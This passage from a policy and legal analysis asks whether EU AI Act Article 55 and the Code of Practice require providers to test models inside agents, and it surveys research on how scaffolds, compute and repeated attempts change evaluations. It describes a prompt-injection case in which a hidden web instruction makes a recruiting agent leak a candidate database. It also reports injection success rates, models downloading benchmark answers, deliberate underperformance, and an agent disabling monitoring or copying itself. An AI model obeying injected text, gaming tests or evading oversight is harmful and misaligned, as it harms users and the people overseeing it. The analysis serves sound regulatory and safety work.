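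Recital 110 supports the broad reading. It states that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life, that they increase with the model's capabilities and reach, and that its autonomy and access to tools influence them. The dangers it lists as deserving attention include the effects of interaction and tool use, such as the ability to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. Testing a model without tools could not reveal much about these effects.

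Recital 114 states that the duties apply whether A provides the model separately or embeds it in a system or product. On its own, this might mean only that A cannot escape Article 55 by selling a finished agent instead of a model. But under the recital, A should also monitor the model after release and cooperate with other companies along the value chain. Neither would make much sense if A were responsible only for the model as supplied. Cooperation also implies, however, that B keeps some of the work. Because these are only recitals, A could argue that they describe good practice without requiring it.

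**Purpose.** Under Article 1, one of the Act's aims is a high level of protection against "the harmful effects of AI systems" (text from AGORA, an archive of AI laws). A model can hurt people only through some system, so an assessment that ignored systems would do little for this aim. But taken alone, this argument goes too far, because it would make A responsible for anything that anyone does with its model. The Act's aims in Article 1 also include supporting innovation and the internal market, and providers could hardly plan for a duty without limits.

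The broad reading fits point (b) better, mainly because of the words "the use" and the two recitals. It is less certain for point (a), which concerns testing the model, and it does not change point (d). In practice, points (a) and (b) are hard to separate, because if A assessed the risks of agents on paper and tested only the bare model, it would have little evidence for its assessment. A reasonable limit is that A must consider *types* of agents it can foresee, such as those that read web pages and send e-mail, but need not examine each product.

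### B's agent under both readings

When the hidden instruction makes B's agent forward C's database, that single leak is not a systemic risk under either reading. The readings differ on what A should have done before releasing the model.

On the narrow reading, A would give the model texts that contain hidden instructions and record how often it obeys them, which requires no mailbox. On the broad reading, A would expect many customers to connect a mailbox, so it would build a test agent with a mock mailbox and a database of invented candidates and check whether the model sends the data away. It would also have to estimate what would happen if the same web page reached thousands of agents in one day.

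If the answer were alarming, A could train the model to be more suspicious or warn companies like B. It could also change its API to require a person's approval for sending e-mails by default, but B could still switch this off.

A might argue that it can skip this work because older models follow hidden instructions just as often, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. If that were true, the argument would have some force on both readings. But A would be safer running the test first, because it could not otherwise know whether a more capable model causes more damage.

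The results differ most when the scaffold produces an ability that the model lacks on its own. Suppose B runs fifty copies of A's model with a shared memory to search for candidates faster, and the group can also break into employers' internal networks. On the narrow reading, this ability belongs to B's system. B has no duties under Article 55, and once the high-risk rules apply, its risk management will concentrate on the dangers of a recruiting tool. On the broad reading, A should have considered such arrangements if they were reasonably foreseeable. Many-copy agents are no longer unusual, so A would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen this one.

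The broad reading does not exclude C's decision to look only at the top five names, because short-staffed employers will predictably rely on a ranking. But simple ranking software can be biased too, and the harm depends heavily on how C organises its work, so Article 55 is unlikely to help much and the duties of B and C matter more.

B keeps all its duties under the broad reading. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model must obtain the model's technical documentation and take the model's known limitations into account in its own risk management. A can tell B more about those limitations if A has tested the model with a mock mailbox. If A has tested only the bare model, B may be the first to discover how the model behaves with access to real e-mail.

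No court has ruled on how far Article 55 extends. If the Commission fined A for failing to consider agents, A could challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which would probably have to decide what "the use" of a model includes.

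## How the Code of Practice brings systems into model assessment

The Code of Practice has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security Chapter is for companies with duties under Article 55. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for the companies that sign it, with detailed measures under each.

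Recital (b) of the chapter addresses the problem of agents, though it does not mention them. Signatories recognise that the chapter is relevant to providers of systemic-risk models "and not AI systems", but also that their assessments and safeguards should take account, "as reasonably foreseeable", of three things outside the model: the architecture of the system, other software that may integrate the model, and the computing resources available when the model runs. All three can change the model's effects, for example by making a safeguard less effective.

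If A has signed the Code, it therefore does not have to assess B's recruiting agent as a product. But when A assesses its own model, it should picture the model inside software like B's, with a loop, a mailbox and enough computing time for dozens of steps. This is close to the broad reading of Article 55.

The chapter's glossary also supports the broad reading. Article 55 leaves open whose "use" of a model counts, but the glossary includes use "by the Signatory or other actors". It also treats a model with access to different tools as versions of the same model. If A offers its model with web search switched on, A has to include that version in its assessment when it is among the most advanced or many people use it. But these definitions apply only within the chapter, and the Act's own definitions prevail if they conflict. A company that has not signed the Code can still argue for the narrow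 reading.

### Which risks and which sources

Before release, a signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

Every signatory's list must include the four risks that Appendix 1.4 calls "specified systemic risks", and A cannot leave one out by arguing that it does not meet every part of the Act's definition.

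| Specified risk | Wording in Appendix 1.4 | How an agent might increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | It could order materials or operate laboratory software |
| Loss of control | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | With access to a computer, it could copy itself or switch off monitoring |
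| Cyber offence | "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" | It could look for weak points in many networks at once |
| Harmful manipulation | "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | It could keep up thousands of personalised conversations |

According to Hacker and colleagues, the list is a compromise. During the negotiations, people disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give equal attention to others, such as risks to fundamental rights. The four listed risks cover fundamental rights only to a limited extent, under manipulation.

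The bias that many recruiting agents might inherit from A's model is therefore not a specified risk. The hidden instruction that makes B's agent leak a database is probably not one either, because "cyber offence" mainly covers models that help people attack others, and here the attacker turns the model against its own user.

A still has to consider both, because signatories must also compile a list of other risks that could be systemic, and the examples they must draw on include risks to non-discrimination and to privacy. They then keep only the risks that meet the Act's three conditions, one of which is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A could drop the bias at this point, but would have to describe its reasoning to the AI Office.

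The Act does not define the "sources" of systemic risk, but the Code's Appendix 1.3 gives a long, open-ended list of them, some inside the model and some outside it. The model capabilities it lists include autonomous operation and "capabilities to use tools", including "computer use". The propensities, or tendencies, include "colluding" with other AI systems and failing to coordinate with them.

The rest of the list covers affordances, meaning what the model can do in a given setting, and other features of its surroundings. It includes "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)", the "level of human oversight", "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems", and the number of people who use systems built on the model. A does not control most of these, because B configures its agent and C decides how to use it.

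The appendix also helps with a case that Article 55 leaves open, where a language model uses a protein-design model as a tool. A signatory would have to treat the protein model as a possible source of biological risk, even if another company provides it. But a source is only a reason to look for a systemic risk, so a model's access to a mailbox does not make every misdirected e-mail a systemic risk.

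### Testing the model with tools

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of "the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The "and/or" presumably lets A test only capabilities where that suits the risk. But some of the testing must be open-ended, so that it can reveal behaviour nobody was looking for. For example, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest studying how the model behaves as part of an agent that pursues a goal over many steps, as well as how it answers single requests.

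Appendix 3.2 covers systems in more detail. It deals with elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability in a test. If a model fails to break into a practice network, it may be incapable of doing so, or the testers may have given it poor instructions and no tools. Signatories must minimise the risk of the second kind of failure, for example by adapting "test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools". They must also guard against a model deliberately underperforming. The next section covers experiments on how much difference a scaffold makes.

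The appendix sets two minimum standards for this work. One is that testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the likely misusers. If A is worried about a criminal gang that attacks hospitals, A's testers need the kind of scaffold and tools that such a gang could build, and they need to fine-tune the model if the gang could do that.

Testers must also match "the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)". This context includes any integration that somebody has planned or considered for the model. It also includes any integration already in use with similar models, if A knows about it and "cannot exclude a similar use" of its own model.

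A plans to sell a recruiting agent, so it must test the model in a scaffold like that agent's. Suppose B's agent runs on a competitor's model of about the same ability, and B advertises that the agent reads websites and sends e-mail without supervision. A knows this and can hardly rule out that B, or a similar firm, will switch to A's model, so A would have to test for this use as well. The test setup only has to be "equivalent", so A can use a mock mailbox and invented candidates and does not need a copy of B's software.

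The standard is weaker for the newest models. The glossary defines a similar model as one with "materially similar capabilities". If A's new model is much more capable than every other model, there may be no similar model in use, and so no existing integrations for A to match. Most customers will presumably move their existing agents to the new model within weeks. Recital (b) still covers those agents because they are foreseeable, but read literally, Appendix 3.2 would require A to match only integrations that somebody had planned or considered for the new model.

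Tests must also be good enough to predict behaviour outside the laboratory. One way to show this is to document how the test environment differs from the real one. A would have to record, for instance, that its mock mailbox held fifty messages while a recruiter's holds fifty thousand. Independent outside evaluators must normally run tests too. Under the appendices, 20 business days is an appropriate period for an evaluation team's work on most risks and methods.

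The release decision depends mainly on the model. For this decision, A must define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of capabilities, though it may add other measures. These tiers would capture an agent's ability to break into networks once A had tested the model with the right tools. They might miss a danger that comes mostly from careless permissions, because those permissions don't make the model more capable. The safety margin that A must leave for poor elicitation and failed safeguards could cover part of this danger. But A chooses its own tiers and margin and justifies them to the AI Office.

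### When an assessment has to be reopened

A sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. Under Measure 7.3(1)(b), the report must explain A's assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and what systems they will build with it. A must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. For example, A might write that it expects most agents to need a person's approval before sending e-mails, and that it would have to reconsider if unattended agents became common. The AI Office can then compare these specific statements with what happens later.

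After release, A has to monitor the model. Measure 3.5(3) requires signatories to monitor it inside any AI systems they provide or deploy, so A must monitor how the model behaves in its own recruiting agent. For B's agent, the measure only gives examples of methods, such as collecting user feedback, logging inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, and watching public forums and software repositories. A will therefore have its best information about its own agent, which may not resemble what most of its customers build.

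Measure 7.6 requires A to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release. Examples are material changes in the model's affordances, such as "access to additional tools" or more computing power when it runs, and in its "integrations into AI systems". Adding a tool does not trigger this duty if it makes no difference to systemic risk.

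The deadline depends on who makes the change. If A adds a code runner to its API, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the feature. If hundreds of customers start connecting the model to bank accounts, A has "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of this. B can connect a bank account in an afternoon, so the new use will usually be well under way before A has assessed it.

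A signatory also sends the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. One exception applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. It is unclear whether they have changed when customers have given the model new tools but A has not altered it, though the definition of affordances suggests that they have.

### Who decides what is foreseeable

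The chapter does not define "reasonably foreseeable". A makes the first judgement about what counts when it chooses its tests and writes down its assumptions. The AI Office reads the report, without redactions unless national security law requires them, and can disagree.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a survey of AI rules in several jurisdictions, criticises the Code for offering too little guidance on turning its requirements into working risk management. This criticism is fair for integrations, because A knows that it should consider foreseeable software, but not how likely or common a type of agent must be before A has to build a test for it.

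The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets a different part of the chapter, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It considers the text's ordinary meaning, the surrounding provisions, related law, the text's purpose and proportionality. If one applied the same methods to "reasonably foreseeable", the purpose would favour including agents, since signatories accept that "purposive interpretation" is particularly important. Proportionality would limit the effort A had to spend on unlikely or minor uses.

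"Reasonably" suggests an objective standard, based on what a competent provider would have expected. But several of the detailed provisions depend on what A actually knows. A must match existing integrations only if they are "known to the Signatory", and must keep a detailed description of how its model is integrated into systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of it. Taken alone, these limits would give a company a reason to avoid finding out how its model is integrated.

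Other provisions make that strategy risky. A has to gather information beyond its own model, using methods such as market analysis and expert interviews, and monitor the model after release. It also accepts that cooperating with companies like B is important. Under recital (g), signatories recognise that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates when they identify risks. If the number of unattended agents doubles every few months, A cannot base its assessment on today's number.

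How much A can find out about B's agent depends largely on where the model runs.

| Fact about B's agent | If B uses A's API | If B runs a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and list of tools | A's servers receive them | A does not see them |
| Web pages that the agent reads | A's servers receive the text | A does not see them |
| Whether a person approves e-mails | A knows only if B says so or the text reveals it | A knows only if B says so |
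| How C's recruiters use the ranking | A probably does not know | A probably does not know |
| What B advertises | A can look it up | A can look it up |

Even when the information reaches A's servers, privacy law or A's contract with B may restrict how A can use it. All of it arrives after release, so for a new model A has to rely on how customers used earlier ones. The Code deals with this uncertainty by requiring A to state its assumptions and revisit them, which works only if A notices when they have become false.

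### Safeguards outside the model

Measure 5.1 lists both training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which changes its weights, and safeguards that operate outside the model. These are examples, and A may choose others, but its safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". If A's case for release depends on a particular safeguard, A must test how well it works, including against people trying to get past it.

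A can monitor and filter the model's inputs and outputs. An instruction hidden in a candidate's website passes through A's servers when B's agent reads the page, so A can scan for it without B's help. A can also check the model's reply, which may contain a request to e-mail the candidate database to an outside address. But A cannot tell from the text alone whether that address belongs to an attacker or to C's payroll company, because only B or C may know who C works with.

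A can stage access to its API, limiting it to vetted customers at first and expanding it as monitoring produces good results. For example, it might let a few firms run unattended agents for some months before it lets everyone do so. This would reveal many ordinary failures, but it is less suited to risks that depend on scale, such as one web page that misleads thousands of agents on the same day.

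Signatories can offer "tools for other actors to use" to reduce the risks of the model. For example, if company B uses signatory A's model to send e-mail, A could supply a component that holds each message until a person approves it. This puts the safeguard in the right place, since B controls the mailbox. But the chapter does not require B to install it, because B has not signed the Code and has no duties under Article 55. A would have to require it in its contract with B.

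**Measures for ecosystems of agents.** Samwald and colleagues mention "model identifications, specialised communication protocols, or incident monitoring tools". With an identification scheme, a job board could recognise a visitor as an agent running on A's model and tell A if hundreds of such agents began to misbehave. These measures address interactions between agents, which no single company can observe in full. They also depend on other companies, because an identifier is of little use if job boards ignore it or agents on other models do not carry one.

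Most of these safeguards depend on A's position between B and the model. Every request passes through A's servers, so A can inspect it, slow it down or refuse it, and can close B's account.

### When anyone can download the weights

A loses that position if it publishes its model's weights. B can then download them and run the agent on its own computers. A's filters no longer check the text unless B installs them, and A cannot log requests, suspend B or vet new customers. Fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals that A trained into the model.

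The chapter has no separate rules for such models, but it takes publication into account in several places. Appendix 1.3 lists "release and distribution strategies" and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk. Safeguards must be appropriate to how A releases the model, and the risks they must withstand include "fine-tuning attacks".

Assessment before release matters much more when A publishes the model's weights. If A rents out its model and finds that the risks are unacceptable, Measure 4.2 gives it the options of restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. If A has published the weights, it can take down its own download page, but it cannot recall the copies that other people have made. A can still stage access before publishing the weights, and Measure 5.1 gives "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially"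 as one example. A could offer the model through an API for six months, study how people use it, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

Elicitation also becomes more demanding. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, so A's testers must assume that a misuser will do so. The safest assumption is that the only remaining safeguard is what the model never learned, for example because A removed dangerous material from the training data. A can also publish a filter alongside the weights, which would help a careful firm like B, but a criminal would not use it.

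The security commitment applies only until A publishes the weights or securely deletes them, since guarding weights that anyone can download is pointless. It also does not apply to a model that is less capable than some model with public weights, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. One company's decision to publish can therefore end another company's security commitment for a less capable model.

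Publishing the weights also helps safety research. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and publication is one accepted way to do this. Outsiders can then build their own scaffolds around the model and report what they find without needing A's permission.

The Digital Omnibus draws a similar distinction between providers that keep control and those that do not. Recital 12, on the new ban on AI systems that generate sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, suggests that providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a web interface, could track and report misuse. After a safeguard has failed, corrective measures need only be reasonable for the particular system, given how the provider released it (for example, as open source). The recital concerns systems under Article 5, not models under Article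 55. Under the Code, the difficulty of correcting a published model is also a reason to be stricter before release.

### What following the Code proves

The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that it is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the chapter's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

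The Code does not create a presumption of conformity. In EU product law, a company that follows a harmonised standard benefits from this presumption, so authorities must treat its product as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus describes the legal effect of the codes as limited and specifies that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which contradicts Hacker et al. and Gardhouse et al., who attribute that effect to the Code. For this reason, the legislators removed the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act. The amended Article 56(6) instead requires the Commission to assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and to publish its assessment of the code's adequacy.

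If A follows the chapter and the AI Office later concludes that Article 55 required more testing of agents, A's compliance with the Code does not settle the dispute. A would still have a good practical argument, because the Commission has called the Code adequate.

The main advantage of signing the Code is in how the Commission enforces the Act. According to the *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it trusts them more because they are open about their measures. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, and companies then decide whether to sign the new version.

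Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A further company, xAI, had signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Meta, which had announced in 2025 that it would not sign, was not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

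Many signatories probably have no systemic-risk model, and this chapter applies to them only if they volunteer one, so the number of signatures is not a good measure of how many companies follow it. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that the computing threshold could soon bring in hundreds of models and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones.

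A provider that has not signed the Code still has every duty in Article 55. It must show by "other adequate means" that it complies and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission also expects it to explain why these measures are sufficient, for instance in a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. Such a provider may face more requests for information and for access to its models for testing by the AI Office. Mätzler reports that the first formal requests, in August 2026, showed that the office expected providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its chapters in some other way.

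A company that has not signed the Code can therefore reject recital (b) and test its model without tools. In a gap analysis, though, it would have to explain how such tests could detect the risks that signatories look for with a scaffold and a mock mailbox.

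## How much the scaffold changes what a test finds

If A tests its model inside an agent, it has to choose a scaffold, a set of tools and a computing budget, and B will probably choose differently. A's test can stand in for a test of B's agent only if these choices have little effect on the result. Researchers have measured that effect by keeping the model fixed and changing what surrounds it, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

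### One model in several scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant questions that required web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model had three tries at each question, and the study collected 5,907 runs. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and acting. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The third made the model write a full plan before using any tools.

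On the harder questions, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffold, compared with 6 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. The simple loop had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. Among the three Anthropic models, the most capable one gained the most from a structured scaffold on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

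Liu and Han (2026) found much smaller effects for coding agents in *What Does a Harness Buy?* ("harness" is another word for scaffold). They tested seven models on repairs to real software in three widely used scaffolds: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Because an unchanged agent can score differently each time it runs, they also repeated runs as a control. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the same scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of these tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of tasks, eight of twelve comparisons between two scaffolds ruled out a difference of more than 5 points.

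There were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with one DeepSeek model, but 8 to 9 points lower than both other scaffolds with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue replies that had reached a length limit.

METR (2026) also found little difference when it compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial products. It measured each model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate, counted in human working time. In random resamples of METR's data, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop 50.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's scaffold only 14.5% of the time. The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage because they are meant for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering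 further help, although there was no user to respond.

These findings are easier to reconcile if one considers what a scaffold lacks. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a coding agent that could read only about 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. One version of the scaffold supplied the whole conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The same model fully solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Liu and Han cite a larger difference, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

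The choice among well-built coding scaffolds often matters little if they give the model enough room to work. But a scaffold that lacks something the task needs can make a capable model look incapable. A test of the bare model is an extreme case, because it leaves out both the tools and the loop. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, notes that models failing without tools or scaffolding often succeed with better elicitation. This is the main empirical argument against letting A test only the bare model for risks that involve acting in the world.

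But adding tools does not always improve a test. When Liu and Han gave their agents web access in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the internet. That was the right decision for measuring programming skill, but B's agent will have internet access, so B may need to know whether the model tends to look for shortcuts.

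Two scaffolds can also produce similar scores in different ways. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared how Claude Opus 4.6 found its answers on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. In Claude Code, the model took 41% of its answers from the text output of unmodified programs and 3% from looking at a figure. In another scaffold, the shares were 21% and 31%. Accuracy also differed between the two. But evaluators can't tell from a score alone which files an agent opened or which programs it ran, and these may matter more for safety than the score does.

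In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) asked whether a larger benchmark would solve the problem. They analysed about 31,000 runs on 22 benchmarks and estimated how well each benchmark would reproduce its own ranking under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves.

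More tasks cannot fully close this gap. Let *V* stand for how much the models differ on average, *W* for how much a model's relative standing depends on the scaffold, and *n* for the number of scaffolds in the test. Even with infinitely many tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark cannot exceed

*V* / (*V* + *W*/*n*).

If *W* is half as large as *V*, the maximum is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, with one scaffold and 1/(1 + 0.125), or about 0.89, with four. A would therefore learn more by repeating some of its tasks in three more scaffolds than by writing thousands of new tasks for the first.

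Hardy and colleagues studied rankings, whereas Article 55 is mostly about what a model can do in absolute terms. But rankings matter in deciding whether a risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities, if that means comparing the most advanced models with lesser ones. A test with only one scaffold might show no difference between two models because the scaffold suited the weaker one.

### More computing time and more attempts

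A model that works on a task for longer, or tries it more often, uses more computing power after training. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied this computing power while keeping the scaffold fixed in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task, and allowed far more tokens than usual. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct.

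| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
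| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve tasks and varied a lot between models. The usual limits on the two software benchmarks are already high, so the small gains there do not mean that computing time is unimportant for software. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models stopped improving early, perhaps because they could not check their own answers.

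The effect is larger for cyberattacks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a security task can take a human before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the most advanced models, this was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Around 8% of the tasks took models more than 10 million tokens to solve. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

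If A stopped its tests at 2.5 million tokens, it might conclude that its model could complete tasks that take a hacker an afternoon. A customer who let the model use more tokens could get it to complete tasks that take nearly two days. A's underestimate would probably grow with each new release, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing time than older ones.

Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. Suppose A's model breaks into a practice network in 5% of attempts. The chance that it fails twenty times in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is about 64%. If A's testers try only five times, they have a 77% chance of seeing no success, and may report that the model cannot break in.

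The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but a model often fails twice for the same reason. Suppose the 5% is an average over two equally common kinds of network, one that the model breaks into on 10% of attempts and one that it can never break into. At least one of twenty attempts then succeeds on 88% of the first kind and none of the second, or 44% of networks overall.

It also assumes that somebody can recognise a success. A hacker can easily tell whether they have got into a network, but someone with twenty different recipes for a dangerous substance will find it harder to tell which one works. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting the model answer repeatedly raised its success rate by 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it was not. Even the lower figure is generous, because they counted a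 run as successful if any of its answers was right.

Failed attempts may also alert the network's defenders. If the defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each one and then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of success within twenty attempts falls from 64% to about 33%. A test in a closed laboratory will not measure this effect unless it includes defenders.

Whether several short attempts work better than one long one can depend on the benchmark. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same number of tokens among ten runs instead of using them all in one, the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rate hardly changed, and three of the newest models did worse. A tester who wants to know what a model can do would have to try both approaches.

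### Safety in different settings

An agent can also become more or less safe when the software around it changes. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, in 60,112 scored tests. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. The third, which splits a question into parts and sends them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points.

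Much of this drop seems to have come from missing answer options. Many of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the third scaffold split one up, it usually left out the options. The copies answered an open question, and a final step had to turn their replies into a choice. Gringras found that asking the same questions with or without options could by itself change the measured score by about 5 to 20 points. So the scaffold may have changed what the test measured more than how the model behaved.

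The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, the third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Meta's Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. None of the four benchmarks measures a systemic risk such as help with cyberattacks, so it is unclear whether refusals of dangerous requests would vary as much.

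The hidden text in a candidate's website is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them. Some developers publish the success rates of such attacks in their system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and safeguards. VentureBeat summarised the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

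In these tests, the setting mattered more than the safeguards. If A had tested only the coding environment, it could have reported a perfect score for a model that was easy to mislead elsewhere. The attempts were also not independent. If each had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in twenty would succeed about 98% of the time, yet the success rate was still below 80% after 200 attempts. Presumably the model resisted some of the attacks however often it faced them.

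Newer models are much more resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. This supports the view that a model's provider can do a lot to reduce prompt injection on its own. But the browser result comes from Anthropic's own software, so it does not show what would happen in B's agent. A 2% success rate is also still high if one web page reaches thousands of agents.

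Some protections exist only in the product. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, updates to the system prompt of its chat service "largely dealt with" certain weaknesses in child safety, and the company was working to fix them when training later models. Anthropic's Opus 5 system card states that the chat service's safety instructions made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. B uses the API and writes its own prompt. Unless B includes similar instructions, its agent will have the bare model's weaknesses, even if A's chat product performs well.

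B's instructions could also make the model behave worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than its recent predecessors to follow system prompt instructions to make knowingly false statements. If B told its agent to assure every candidate that a person had read their application, the model might well do so.

### What developers disclose about elicitation

Readers can't judge any of these results without knowing how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's capabilities. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation with what the Code of Practice requires. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their methods. The comparison lists "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It covers only published information, and a company that has signed the Code may tell the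 AI Office more in its Model Report.

Anthropic's disclosures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most detailed. The company reported giving the model flexible token limits and a terminal in cyber tests, and using a "helpful-only" version in tests on chemical, biological and similar weapons. Developers train this version not to refuse, so that testers can see what information the model can provide. OpenAI also listed this technique for GPT-5, along with scaffolding and prompting, but did not specify which tests used them.

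OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts per task in its cyber tests, and Google DeepMind between 10 and 50. If each attempt at a task independently had a 5% chance of success, 10 attempts would produce at least one success 40% of the time, and 50 attempts would do so 92% of the time. One developer could therefore report an ability that another missed, even if their models were equally capable.

Some developers also explain in their safety policies how they decide how much effort to put into elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promises to extrapolate its elicitation to the resources of likely misusers. The developer lists fine-tuning, multi-agent setups and "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance". This closely resembles the Code's standard, but the review notes that the developer does not specify what resources it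 assumes those misusers have.

By 2026, at least one developer had defined its highest level of cyber risk in terms that evaluators could check only by giving the model tools. In a post about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes this threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. In an update to its section on alignment, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

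### Does a strong test cover weaker systems?

A might argue that a strong test gives an upper bound on what any integration can do, so it doesn't need to imitate anyone's product. On this view, if A's testers build the best scaffold they can, allow plenty of computing time and still cannot get the model to break into a network, B's less sophisticated agent will not manage it either. METR's results offer some support, since two commercial coding products did no better than METR's own general scaffolds.

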